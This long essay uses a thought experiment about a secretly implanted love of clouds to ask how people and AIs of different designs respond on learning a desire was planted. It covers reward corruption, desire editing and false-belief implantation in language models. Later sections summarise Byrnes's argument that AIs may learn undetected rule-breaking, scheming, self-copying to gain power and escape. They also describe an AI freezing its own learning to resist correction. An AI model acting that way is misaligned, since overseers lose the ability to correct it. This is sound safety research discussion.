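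Talbert thinks the nephew could resent it even if she disapproved of her own weakness. He borrows the philosopher Gary Watson's idea that strong desires usually seduce people and seldom overpower them, and being seduced isn't much of an excuse. This is convincing about the nephew, but it is less useful on a Saturday when nobody is waiting for her, because it concerns how she treats other people, not whether she should keep a harmless desire.

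### Whether it went round her judgement

Alfred Mele thinks origin sometimes matters. Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* adapts Mele's case of two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is equally talented but values many other things above philosophy, for reasons she has examined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's values and wipe out any that compete with them. Beth then stays late at the office to review a manuscript. Her mind now matches Ann's in the relevant respects, so an account like Frankfurt's must treat the two alike. Yet Beth doesn't seem responsible for staying late, and Ann would be.

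From cases like this, Mele derives a set of conditions. He holds that a person is not responsible for an action if all of these are true:

1. For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she didn't consent and for which she wasn't responsible, suddenly and radically changed her values so that the action attracted her.
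4. Either the new values leave her practically unable to do otherwise, or any values that could lead her to do otherwise also come from the manipulation and are radically unlike her old ones.

The cloud-watcher is very different from Beth. None of her old values ruled out liking clouds, the liking may have grown slowly, and she still has plenty of other things she would rather not miss. These differences don't prove that she is responsible for acting on the liking, because Mele offers his conditions as sufficient to remove responsibility, not as the only way to lose it.

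She may be closer to Carl, another of Mele's characters, who has resolved to eat no snacks for six months. He gets a couple of medium-strength urges a day and gives in on about one day in ten. Someone secretly flashes a message that gives him one more urge of the usual strength, and he eats a snack. Mele finds it plausible that Carl is responsible, provided he is responsible when he gives in to similar urges that nobody caused. If the cloud-watcher could resist her implanted urge as easily as Carl could resist his, she had no better excuse than he did when she left her nephew at the station.

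Cyr objects that Mele doesn't say at what point Carl's responsibility would disappear if the influence on him were gradually strengthened until he was as thoroughly manipulated as Beth. Cyr thinks it would shrink gradually and never reach zero. He thinks even Beth is slightly responsible on the first evening, but much less so than Ann, because Beth had so little control over the values she acted on.

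Two features of Beth's case help explain why a desire's origin seems to matter. First, the brainwashers bypassed her. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* explains bypassing as changing someone's attitudes in a way that goes around her capacities for control over her mental life. Second, Beth may be stuck with the result. Mele calls a value unsheddable over a period if the person can neither eradicate it nor significantly weaken it. The implant certainly bypassed the cloud-watcher, but whether she could shed the desire depends on the period considered.

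### The day before and the year after

On the day before the confession, the cloud-watcher had no reason to want to lose her interest in clouds. If she had tried, every look would have renewed it, because the experimenter was still pressing the button. A year later, with the implant off, she has had hundreds of chances to find clouds dull, and she knows enough to seek out those chances if she wants to be rid of the desire. If she still has the desire, she has kept it when she could have dropped it.

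| Account | The day before | A year later, with the implant off and the desire intact |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Irrational if facts she hasn't yet heard would extinguish it | Rational, if she has often thought about those facts |
| Christman, 1991 | Not autonomous, because she would have resisted the implant | Still not autonomous |
| Christman, 2009 | Depends on how she would feel if she knew | Autonomous, if she has reflected and doesn't feel alienated |
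| Frankfurt | Her own, if she has no reservations | Her own, if she has none now |
| Mele | Doubtful, because it bypassed her and she can't easily shed it | Much more likely to be her own |

Mele continues Beth's story with a case that resembles the last row. After a year of hard philosophical work, Beth embraces her new values as part of a way of life that supports what she has always valued most, which the brainwashers didn't change. Cyr agrees that she is now more responsible than she was. But if reflective approval is what counts, he doesn't see why she couldn't have embraced the values as soon as she woke up with them.

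The cloud-watcher's case suggests an answer. On the day of the confession, she has hardly ever looked at a cloud without the implant's help since the training began. She can't know how much she would enjoy one unaided, so if she approves of the desire that evening, she is guessing. After a year she knows what the sky is like without the implant, and her approval rests on experience the experimenter didn't supply.

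But she may keep the desire for a year without choosing it. She may never have thought about it, or she may have avoided looking at the sky and so left the old value uncorrected. If the experimenter left the device on, she can't learn from that year what she would like without his interference. Time helps only if she has looked at the sky with the device off and has considered stopping.

### Whether the desire gives her a reason

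Even a desire that is fully her own might give her no reason to satisfy it. To make this point, Parfit imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, but going without for more than an hour would be very painful. You have a lifetime's supply, so you never have to go without. You would have preferred not to become an addict, and you always mildly regret becoming one.

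One theory of what makes a life go well adds up all the desires a person satisfies and subtracts the ones she doesn't, with stronger desires counting for more. If each morning's injection counts for 10 and each day's regret for −2, then on this theory the drug improves your life by 8 a day. Parfit finds this absurd because he sees nothing good in having such a desire and satisfying it. The experimenter could defend himself with the same calculation, since he gave the cloud-watcher thousands of strong desires that are easy to satisfy.

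Parfit considers ignoring any desire that its owner would prefer not to have, but this rule fails for pain. Someone in agony desperately wants it to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, since without it she wouldn't be in pain. Ignoring the desire would imply that agony isn't bad for her. He concludes that only "global" preferences should count, meaning preferences about one's whole life or about a part of it considered as a whole. By this standard, the drug makes your life worse because you would prefer a life without the addiction. The cloud-watcher, likewise, should consider whether she would rather have her years of cloud-watching, taken as a whole, in her life.

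Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, doubts that the drug example works. He finds it hard to imagine someone feeling no pleasure while getting something she still wants very strongly and knows she is getting. If the injections are pleasant, the addict is like someone who comes to crave a food every day after a friend introduces her to it, and who can always get it. Nobody thinks this kind of reliable supply is a misfortune when the craving is for morning coffee. Heathwood compares the wish to be free of such a craving to a preference against innocent pleasures that remains from a severe religious upbringing.

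The right comparison for the cloud-watcher depends on what the device did. If it made looking at the sky pleasant, she is like the coffee drinker, and her desire gives her as good a reason as most people have for their hobbies. If it only drew her eyes upwards, she is closer to Parfit's addict. Addiction research that separates wanting from liking makes Parfit's example easier to believe than Heathwood allows, though it doesn't show that people feel no pleasure when they get what they want.

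Parfit also shows why the cloud-watcher's being glad of her desire doesn't settle the matter. Suppose he stays home to read *King Lear* and never regrets it. He might have gone to a party instead and never regretted that either. If being glad of his choice proved that it was the better one, each evening would be better than the other. Similarly, the cloud-watcher may be glad of her life at the window, but she might have been just as glad of a life spent on crosswords. To compare the two lives, she would need to know how strong her preferences would have been in each.

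In later work, Parfit (2001) holds that facts provide reasons by counting in favour of a desire or an action. On this view, if something about a sky full of cirrus makes it worth looking at, the cloud-watcher had a reason to look even before the implant, and everyone else has one too. The implant made her respond to that reason. If the experimenter had made her love the sight of drains instead, there might be no such reason to look at them, however sincerely she loved them. Someone who thinks that desires themselves give reasons will reply that many people have harmless tastes for things with no special merit, and that it would be harsh to tell these people they have no reason to indulge their tastes.

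### Keeping what one already has

Parfit's answer relies on the cloud-watcher's preference about her life as a whole, but people tend to prefer the life they already have. Felipe De Brigard studied this tendency by reversing Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that gives people any experiences they like. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, which philosophers often took to show that people value contact with reality. In De Brigard's version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door, tells you that your entire life so far has been a computer program because of a mix-up, and offers to unplug you.

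De Brigard gave students versions of the story that differed in what they revealed about life outside, and published the results in 2010 in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*

| What the students learned about their real life | Chose to stay in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% |
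| It is not at all like the life they know | 59% |

Nearly all the students would have left in every version if they had valued reality above everything else, and most would presumably have left for Monaco if they had cared only about pleasant experiences. De Brigard attributes the results to people's reluctance to abandon the life they are used to, whether it is real or simulated. He still holds this view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025), where he also mentions aversion to risk.

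Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, likewise argues that an irrational preference for the status quo best explains why people refuse Nozick's machine. When he asked people to choose for a stranger, their answers differed by 12 percentage points from those of people choosing for themselves. Removing the stranger's attachment to either life changed the answers by another 12 points. This preference therefore seems real, but it leaves much of people's reluctance unexplained.

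Staying in the simulation is not always irrational, either. Basil Smith pointed out that leaving would mean losing everyone you know, an argument that *Experience machine experiments* takes up in a later survey. Someone who stays for her friends has a good reason.

De Brigard's stranger at the door, like the man behind the mirror, reveals that something artificial lies behind a life that seemed ordinary. His results suggest that the cloud-watcher might keep her desire largely because she already has it. She could check by asking a neighbour who has never cared about the sky whether she would accept a free, safe implant that made her love clouds. If the neighbour would refuse, and the cloud-watcher would refuse a free, safe operation to remove her own love of clouds, the merits of cloud-watching can't easily explain both answers.

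Heathwood describes a similar reluctance to gain new desires. In his example, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. Heathwood thinks you would be better off accepting, because you would satisfy far more of your desires. He would still refuse, and he doesn't think this is irrational. If he is right, the neighbour can reasonably refuse the implant and the cloud-watcher the operation. But then her wish to keep her desire is weak evidence that it has made her life better.

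### How an implant differs from an upbringing

The cloud-watcher never consented to her enjoyment of sugar or her fear of heights, which came from evolution. Nor did she consent to her liking for tidy rooms, which her parents taught her through thousands of smiles and frowns when she was too young to question them. If her love of clouds is foreign to her because she never consented to it, a large part of her character is foreign too. Philosophers who think origin matters therefore have to explain why an implanted desire is less her own than one she got from evolution or her upbringing.

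Cyr argues that manipulation isn't different in kind from the luck that shapes a child's character. The first time a child is responsible for an action, he acts from a character he has only by luck. Cyr sees no relevant difference between this child and a manipulated adult like Beth, so he concludes that Beth can be responsible too, unless nobody is ever responsible for anything.

Mele replies that even small children have some control over their values, because they see the consequences of what they do and adjust. He imagines that manipulators work overnight on Mickey, a kind little boy, and replace his values with those of a rascal. Blaming Mickey for being unkind the next morning would seem unfair. Cyr answers that Mickey's earlier control was too slight to make him responsible for his values, so losing it can't matter much. He accepts that others may judge such cases differently, and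 neither side can settle the disagreement except by appealing to more cases.

Adults also change without choosing to. Cyr considers a despicable man who undergoes a religious conversion, finds new values in himself, and does something good because of them. Cyr gives him a little credit at first, and more as he lives with his new character and works on it. The man would deserve no credit if sudden change from outside removed all responsibility.

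One suggestion is that manipulation is distinctive because it tampers with a character that already exists. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) describes this suggestion and a case that challenges it. In a world where earlier events fix everything that happens later, a goddess called Diana creates a fertilised egg, knowing that it will grow into an ordinary man, Ernie, who in thirty years will do a particular thing she wants. She never tampers with Ernie's character, because he has none when she acts. If he still seems to be her instrument, tampering doesn't fully explain what makes manipulation distinctive.

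Tampering also explains less in the cloud-watcher's case than in Beth's, because the brainwashers erased values Beth had spent years refining, while the experimenter mostly added one. He left the cloud-watcher with less time for crosswords, but a new friend or job might have done the same.

The experimenter's intentions don't set the implant apart either. Parents intend to shape their children, and many succeed, at least for a while. If lightning had altered the cloud-watcher's reward system and given her the same love of clouds, she would have nobody to be angry with, but the desire would have bypassed her judgement just as completely.

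A better candidate is that the cloud-watcher had no chance to answer back. A child can sulk, argue and notice that her friends' parents do things differently, and this affects what she learns from her own parents even before she can reason well. The cloud-watcher couldn't decline the implant's reward, which arrived whatever she thought of the man who sent it. But people can't answer back to evolution either, so this distinguishes the implant from a good upbringing but not from the source of an evolved desire such as a sweet tooth.

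Secrecy made this worse. People usually know that their parents influenced them and that bodies crave sugar, so they can allow for these influences. The cloud-watcher couldn't allow for the implant until the confession. Now she may even understand this desire better than most of her others, because she knows when it began, what produced it and how to unlearn it.

The experimenter still has power over her, and of all the ways he differs from evolution and her parents, this matters most for what she should do. Evolution won't change her tastes during her lifetime, and her parents lost most of their influence when she left home. But as long as the device is in her head and he has the button, he can renew her interest in clouds whenever it fades, or train her to love drains instead. That gives her a strong reason to have the device removed, but not to give up clouds. He wronged her by implanting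 the device, and she can hold that against him and still enjoy clouds.

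## How the answer depends on the way an AI is built

The cloud-watcher can't choose how her brain learns. Engineers who build an AI can choose how it learns, and their choice may decide what happens when it finds out that someone planted one of its desires. Suppose an AI takes her place at the window. It controls a camera, and it spends hours pointing the camera at wispy clouds because a man secretly arranged for it to want to. Then he stops interfering and tells the AI what he did, and the AI believes him. Four simple designs would lead to different results:

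| Design | Just after the disclosure | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed goal of looking at clouds | It keeps looking | It keeps looking |
| Reward counts as evidence of what is valuable | Its interest drops to what it was before the planted rewards | Its interest stays there unless new evidence arrives |
| A value function that keeps learning | It keeps looking | Its interest has faded, if it has kept looking without reward |
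| A network whose weights stay frozen after training | It may act differently while it has the news in front of it | It looks at clouds as before whenever the news is missing |

Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts. Real systems can mix these designs, but each design shows a different way that learning a fact can change a desire or leave it unchanged.

### A goal that no experience can change

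An agent with a fixed goal scores every plan by one standard. If the standard is hours of cloud-watching, a plan to give up clouds scores zero. The agent may learn and believe that a stranger chose its goal, but this doesn't change the score, which depends only on hours of cloud-watching.

Discovering that the desire was implanted can still change what the agent does. It knows that a man with a transmitter might interfere again, so it may avoid him or change the locks. It also has the usual reason to protect its goal from anyone who offers to correct the mistake. The optimist's "definitely" is most likely to be right for an agent like this.

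Even here, only the score is fixed. An AI would have to store its goal in terms of something it has learned to recognise, such as a cloud, and further learning can change what it recognises as one. If it discovers that many of its favourite clouds are trails left by aircraft, it has to decide whether they still count.

### Reward as evidence

Engineers could instead build an AI that treats reward as evidence about what is valuable, much as people treat a thermometer reading as evidence about the weather. Someone who learns that the thermometer was hanging over a radiator ignores the reading at once.

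Suppose the AI starts out thinking there is a 0.1 probability that clouds are worth looking at, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then receives three reward signals, each 4.5 times as likely if clouds are valuable as if they aren't. Each signal multiplies the odds by 4.5:

odds = 1/9 × 4.5 × 4.5 × 4.5 ≈ 10.1

The probability rises from 0.1 to 0.33, then 0.69, then 0.91. The man then explains that he would have sent the signals whatever clouds were worth. Each signal was therefore equally likely either way, so the AI should have multiplied the odds by 1 each time, and the probability returns to 0.1.

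The AI can discard the planted signals without first looking at the sky and being disappointed. Three hundred would be as easy to discard as three, whereas long training might leave a person with a stubborn habit. But the AI discards only the planted signals. If it had also found that clouds help it forecast rain, and this was three times as likely if clouds are worth looking at as if they are not, it would end up with a probability of 0.25 that they are worth looking at.

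Two groups studied agents of this general kind in 2017. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) deals with honest mistakes. In its example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross grass and dirt. She never thinks about lava, so her function doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the function literally drives into any lava in its path.

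Their robot asks what Alice's function reveals about her real goal. They assume that a designer is likely to write a particular function to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by her own standards, in the environment she had in mind:

probability of writing the function ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

The number β represents how good the robot thinks Alice is at writing reward functions. There was no lava in training, so her function would have worked equally well whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. If the robot considered the two equally likely at first, it still does, and a cautious robot goes around the lava. In simulated grid worlds, this robot avoided lava that a robot that followed her function literally drove through.

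In the cloud story, the man's button presses accurately reported what he wanted, because he really did want the AI to look at clouds. An AI built to work out its designer's wishes would take his confession as confirmation, if it regarded him as its designer, but an AI built to work out what is good for its owner would disregard the button presses. Engineers who use this method must therefore decide what reward is supposed to be evidence of. The man's confession doesn't change that decision, so what the AI is trying to find out remains a fixed goal, even when it changes its mind about clouds.

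### If the AI doubts the confession

The return to 0.1 also requires the AI to believe the man completely, and he has just admitted to deceiving it for months. If it concludes that his story is 80% likely to be true, its estimate becomes

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.91 ≈ 0.26

At 50%, the AI would still put the probability that clouds are valuable at about 0.5, five times its starting estimate.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the true reward from the reward an agent observes, which a bug, a broken sensor or a manipulator may have altered. In one example, a household robot finds that it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. The robot might suspect that this reward is false and go back to baking cakes, but from what it has observed, the reward for cakes could equally be the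 false one.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that if any true reward and any kind of corruption are possible, no strategy does well in the worst case. Rewards in its model lie between 0 and 1. Every world the robot might be in has a mirror world, where each true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r* and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards stay the same. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns 80 out of a possible 100 in true reward in one, it earns 20 in the other. Any strategy's worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst strategy.

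A trustworthy confession breaks this deadlock by identifying the false reward. An untrustworthy one is just another signal that may be corrupted. Someone who wanted to remove a good value from an AI of this design could falsely claim to have planted it. The AI would give up values it ought to keep if it trusted everyone, and would hold on to planted ones if it trusted no one.

Everitt and colleagues suggest giving the agent situations in which its designers have made sure that the reward is correct, such as a laboratory with tested sensors, and richer sources of information, such as stories about what people value. They also suggest making the agent choose with some randomness instead of always pursuing the highest reward it has seen, which helps if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. But they show that an agent that tries to correct for the corruption by reasoning carefully about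 probabilities can still do almost as badly as possible, even when only a limited number of situations can be corrupt. The cloud calculation is easy because someone has told the AI exactly which signals to ignore.

### Learning that continues and learning that stops

An AI whose value function keeps learning would gradually lose its desire through unrewarded looks, like the cloud-watcher in the worked example. The loss may still be quick, because an AI with a camera could take twelve looks in a minute, while hers took days or months.

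Companies usually release a language model with frozen weights. If a user tells such a model that its makers planted its fondness for clouds, the news becomes part of the text the model works from and may affect every later answer in that conversation. The weights don't change, so the next conversation starts with the old fondness and without the news. Software can save the news in a file and show it to the model each time, but any effect on the fondness would end if someone deleted the file, so removing the fondness permanently takes more training.

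Byrnes warns against treating a language model as a brain with its learning switched off. He expects brain-like AGI, a hypothetical general AI that learns by methods similar to the brain's, to keep its beliefs and desires in separate parts. In *Self-dialogue*, he points out that a language model has no obvious boundary between expecting the next word to be "a" and wanting it to be "a". The optimist's argument that new information changes beliefs but not desires depends on such a boundary.

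### Implanting a desire on purpose

Some researchers would like to implant a lasting desire in an AI. Byrnes described a plan of this kind in 2023 and introduced it with a story about the moon. The person you admire most tells you, at an impressionable moment, that the moon is the most wonderful thing there is, and you become a moon-lover. You now like moon posters and the idea of going to the moon, and the thought of a villain blowing it up upsets you.

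Byrnes proposed to produce the same result in a brain-like AGI by editing its value function:

1. The AI learns about the world until it has a concept of human flourishing.
2. Engineers look for the activity inside the network that represents this concept, perhaps by recording what happens when someone in a video says the words. They then check that they haven't found the concept of a person saying "human flourishing" in a video.
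3. They give the concept a very high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.
4. They switch off the process that changes desires or, more realistically, limit it so that this desire can't fade and no other can become as strong.

The AI keeps learning facts, because otherwise it couldn't do anything important. It could also work out that it should recharge its batteries, since it can't promote human flourishing without power.

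The man with the button could only reward behaviour, and credit assignment determined what that behaviour would make attractive. In this plan, the engineers choose the object of the desire directly and don't need to keep the edit secret. If the AI learned about the edit, it would judge any plan to reverse it by the value it now puts on human flourishing, so it should respond much as an agent with a fixed goal does.

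*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* groups this plan with John Wentworth's 2022 proposal, "Just Retarget the Search". Wentworth expects a capable AI to contain a general process that searches for ways to reach a goal. He wants engineers to find where the AI represents its goal and point the search at a better goal. The main difference between the proposals is that Byrnes expects a separate store of desires, while Wentworth expects training to produce one large structure that holds beliefs and desires together.

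Seth Herd, who has written about similar plans, described how this might feel to a person. Someone asks you to think about doing whatever he tells you, and records your brain activity to make sure you really are. Later, while you sleep, he recreates that activity and strengthens its connections to your dopamine system. You wake up and discover you love the idea of doing what he says.

Byrnes's theory implies that if he then told you what he had done, you would still love the idea that morning. But your brain would keep learning. As you obeyed him, you would find some of his orders tedious or humiliating and come to like the idea less. That is why the plans for AI include a step that limits further learning.

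Herd thinks nobody can yet do this safely to an AI, though engineers could make several attempts on a system less capable than a person if they kept it isolated. His method also requires that they can read the network well enough to notice if the AI is deceiving them.

Engineers can already do something cruder. In 2024 Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, amplified the activity inside Claude that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude then brought up the bridge in answer to almost any question, and said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form. Anthropic kept this activity high while Claude ran, rather than training Claude to like bridges. The method therefore resembled Mr. B.'s stimulator, which made him love Johnny Cash until its battery died.

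### Trouble with freezing a desire

By 2025 Byrnes had become more pessimistic about such plans. He considers it a minor problem that the result depends on exactly which desires the AI has when its learning stops, which may depend on accidents of training. He thinks the major problem is that concepts change as an AI learns, so a desire attached to a concept rests on "a foundation of shifting sand".

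His example is an AI that wants to be helpful and meets an unhappy religious fundamentalist. Talking the man out of his faith might fit parts of the AI's concept of helping and conflict with others. A person would imagine the outcome from different angles and consult her moral reactions until she reached a view. An AI with a frozen desire has no such reactions. It might settle the question almost at random, or do nothing. It might also replace its confused concept with new ones that have no value attached, and become indifferent.

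Knowledge alone could end a desire by changing the concepts an AI thinks with. Suppose engineers permanently fix the value an AI puts on wispy clouds, and the AI then learns to describe the sky entirely by temperature, pressure and the size of water droplets. If it stops thinking in terms of clouds, the value is still there but nothing activates it. Learning that the value was implanted is unlikely to have this effect, since it doesn't change how the AI thinks about clouds.

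Byrnes thinks people underestimate the problem because "human flourishing" is partly another word for "good". When a person asks whether some strange future would count as flourishing, she is asking whether it seems good to her, so the concept appears to work well in new cases. One reader replied that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they picked up in training. Byrnes had anticipated this point, arguing that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these cases aren't truly new to the models. His argument is hard to test because researchers can't easily think of a case that nobody has written about.

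Byrnes restated the difficulty as two dilemmas in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). One, the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", concerns an AI that learns its gut reactions from labels, such as those from a system that marks statements as honest or dishonest. If the labels keep changing its reactions, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels are wrong, and the AI will learn the wrong reactions. If the labels stop changing its reactions, the AI will keep learning facts, and its old reactions will no longer mean what they used to.

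The "value drift dilemma" is about whether to lock in an AI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If they aren't locked in, nobody can predict what the AI will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. Locking them in prevents the AI from improving morally, and its values may fail when the world changes.

Byrnes finds all of these options unacceptable and says he kept going back and forth between them. For now he leans towards letting both reactions and values keep changing, since people already live that way. He hopes the AI would use foresight to protect the values it cares about. He also corrects his earlier reading of the story of Omega and the aliens, which linked compassion to learning that pauses when no person is present. He now thinks that pausing by itself produces phobias and an aversion to risk. Kindness depends on the reward responding to the right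 thing, such as the belief that the aliens are happy.

### Why an hour can matter

The pessimist asked whether it matters if the desire ends immediately or eventually. For an AI that can edit itself, the timing may matter more than anything else.

An AI that can set its own learning rate, the fraction α in the update rule, to zero can make a desire permanent that would otherwise fade within minutes, if it acts soon enough. In the worked example, the value of looking at clouds is 0.96 at the time of the confession, and the value of crosswords is 0.3. If the AI sets α to zero as soon as it hears the confession, it will value clouds at 0.96 for as long as it runs. If it does so after three unrewarded looks, the value stays at 0.70 and it still always chooses clouds. If it waits for twelve looks, the value has fallen to 0.27, and it locks in a preference for crosswords.

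*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* lists other ways to do this. An AI could build a successor with the same desires and different learning rules, or give itself a button that lets it inspect each change to its desires and undo any it dislikes. People have nothing comparable, since the cloud-watcher can't stop her brain from learning when she looks up.

A mild liking for clouds may not give an AI a reason to edit itself, but a planted wish for a permanent network of cloud observatories would, because it concerns the distant future. Telling the AI that the wish was planted could then prompt the edit, because the AI would learn that the wish will fade and that somebody may try to remove it. Engineers who discover that they have trained an AI to want the wrong thing would be wise to correct the desire, or remove the AI's access to its own code, before they explain the mistake to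 it.

In *Self-dialogue*, the optimist welcomes self-editing because an AI that has acquired good desires could switch off its own TD learning before later training corrupted them. The pessimist replies that there would be no good desires to save. He expects that by the time an AI is clever enough to plan around future changes to its desires, years of imperfect rewards will have given it bad ones, which self-editing would then preserve.

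### What the cloud story was meant to show

The pessimist's expectation comes from the dialogue's main argument, which is about a brain-like AGI whose rewards depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. He claims that this AGI will come to care about outward behaviour, want to do things like grabbing the reward button, and scheme, which means pretending to cooperate while looking for a chance to do something terrible. The optimist told the cloud story to cast doubt on the claim about the button.

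He then designed a training method around it. The AI writes and sends an email. Software pauses the AI while people read the email and score it, then restarts the AI and delivers the reward directly. To the AI, the reward seems to come as soon as it presses "send", and it never sees anyone smile, frown or press a button. The optimist expects sending a good email to come to feel satisfying in itself, as looking at clouds does.

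The pessimist had argued that an AI that explored every possibility would end up wanting only reward. In his reply, he accepted that if an AI gets the most reward by recharging batteries under certain conditions, it might simply want to do that. He also conceded that an AI might avoid getting caught without ever thinking about it, because it might just dislike cheating that people can see.

Besides his concession about a visible reward button, the optimist accepted that this kind of reward can't make an AI care about its own motives. Suppose people reward an AI for saying what it believes. Eventually it says something it is only 95% sure of and gets the same reward, and then something it is 90% sure of. Its value function comes to favour saying such things whether or not it believes them.

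From here the pessimist builds the argument that wins the debate:

1. An AI can't learn what the rules are without sometimes breaking them.
2. The people who score its behaviour miss some of the violations.
3. "Follow the rules" therefore earns reward only some of the time, while "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" earns it consistently.
4. TD learning gradually shifts value to whatever predicts reward best, so the AI comes to like breaking rules undetected.
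5. A capable AI will see that undetected rule-breaking can also work on a large scale. It could, for example, copy itself to the internet, where the copy could gather money and power to help it with almost anything it wants.

None of this requires the AI to want reward. The pessimist imagines an AI that enjoys films of happy people because they happen to trigger its reward. It starts making its own films and finds by accident that certain strange textures feel even better to watch, so it aims for those next time. It moves step by step towards whatever the reward function scores highest, without planning to.

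Hiding the button keeps the AI from learning to want it, but the AI still learns to deceive the people who score its work, because they can't see everything it does.

### Objections to the pessimistic ending

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes argues that giving an AI fake chances to escape, and punishing it whenever it takes one, would teach it to recognize which escapes fail but wouldn't stop it from wanting to escape. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. One day there is a riot, the guards are dead, the front door is open and a bus is waiting to take everyone abroad. The prisoner gets on the bus because he still wants freedom and can see that this escape is likely to work.

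However, the prisoner wanted freedom long before anyone punished him, while the AI's liking for undetected rule-breaking has to come from training. The optimist suggests that if traps caught the AI early and often enough, the liking might never develop, because a weak AI couldn't tell a trap from a real opportunity. The pessimist replies that traps for dramatic crimes wouldn't catch everyday flattery and concealment, and that getting away with these would give the AI the same liking.

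The step from small evasions to seizing power is the weakest part of the argument. Very few of the many people who bend the truth when it is safe go on to plot coups. Byrnes says the AI could move gradually from flattery to manipulation to mind control. After a reader criticised this passage, he gave it less emphasis and acknowledged that it isn't decisive. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that the system which assigns rewards could become cleverer along with the AI. Byrnes grants that this might keep the AI from sliding very far, but he still expects the reward system to miss some violations and so leave an AI that would misbehave if it were sure of success.

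He also admits the argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always find the strategy that earns the most reward. He doesn't claim it describes the chatbots of 2025, whose abilities came mostly from imitating human text. He thinks it could apply to later language models if they came to get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning.

According to Byrnes, some human rewards respond to thoughts as well as behaviour, which is why people don't all turn out this way. One reader objected that this only moves the problem. If a reward depends on an internal sign of sincerity, an AI could learn to follow the rules unless it can fake the sign. Byrnes partly agreed, and noted that curiosity is a reward of this kind and makes the problem worse.

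By 2026 he was asking whether his own honesty would pass the test. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures someone catching him, which suggests that a superintelligent version of him, with no such fear, might lie freely. But he found that he worries about being caught even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and that he hardly minds annoying people when he is sure he is right. He concluded that he takes pride in being honest, and that such pride could survive in an agent far more powerful than everyone around it, but only if its designers set up its rewards correctly.

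## Tests on language models told of their implanted beliefs

In tests similar to the experimenter's confession, researchers plant something in a language model, warn the model about it or contradict it, and then check whether it survives. They nearly always plant a belief, such as a wrong oven temperature, rather than a desire. No published experiment seems to have given a model a preference, told the model where the preference came from, and then measured the preference again.

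Most existing experiments challenge the model within a single conversation, which doesn't change its weights. They can show whether telling a model that its beliefs were implanted affects its later answers in that conversation, but not whether it changes the model permanently. A model's description of its beliefs may also not match its behavior.

### How to implant something in a model

The easiest way to implant a belief in a language model is to write it into the prompt, the text the model works from. A system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's first message) might include the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

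Synthetic document finetuning takes more work. Researchers describe a world in which the false claim is true, use another model to generate thousands of documents from that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and train the target model on them.

A researcher can also interfere while the model is working. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and someone can alter that text and let the model continue from the altered version. Or the researcher can add a signal to the model's internal activity, which is known as activation steering. For each piece of text, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers. The researcher records these numbers for prompts about London, say, and for neutral prompts, and works out the difference. Adding a multiple of that difference pushes the model towards London:

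new activity = old activity + strength × difference

| Method | What the researcher alters | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model works from | No |
| Edited reasoning | The model's written reasoning | No |
| Added signal | The model's activity while it works | No |
| Synthetic documents, or training on example replies | The weights, through training | Yes |
| Direct edit of a stored fact | The weights, without training | Yes |

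Only a change to the weights carries over into new conversations by itself.

### False facts that survive a warning

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared prompts, synthetic documents and direct edits as ways to implant beliefs, mainly in the model Llama 3.3 70B. They counted a model as believing a claim if it answered, acted and processed information as if the claim were true. They used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to blatant errors such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, they trained a model on 40,000 invented documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages so that it wouldn't bring the fact up all the time. For the prompting method, another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, and they kept the best.

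Direct edits failed to produce coherent beliefs. Prompts and documents both worked well at first. When given a practical task, such as writing software for a smart oven, models that had received the false fact through either prompts or documents usually relied on it unless it was blatantly wrong.

The researchers then added an instruction that began "You were just finetuned on something false" and asked for an answer based on common sense and what the model really believed. Belief in the false facts dropped substantially in the prompted models but only slightly in the models trained on documents.

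The results were similar when a second model pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth over four turns of debate. The prompted models often gave in, but the document-trained ones mostly maintained the false claim and often tried to persuade the second model of it. Longer reasoning didn't correct the false beliefs either. A version of Qwen3-32B that had learned the wrong oven temperature wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice, but still settled on 450°F. Across the facts tested, the model rarely switched between the false and true claims partway through its reasoning.

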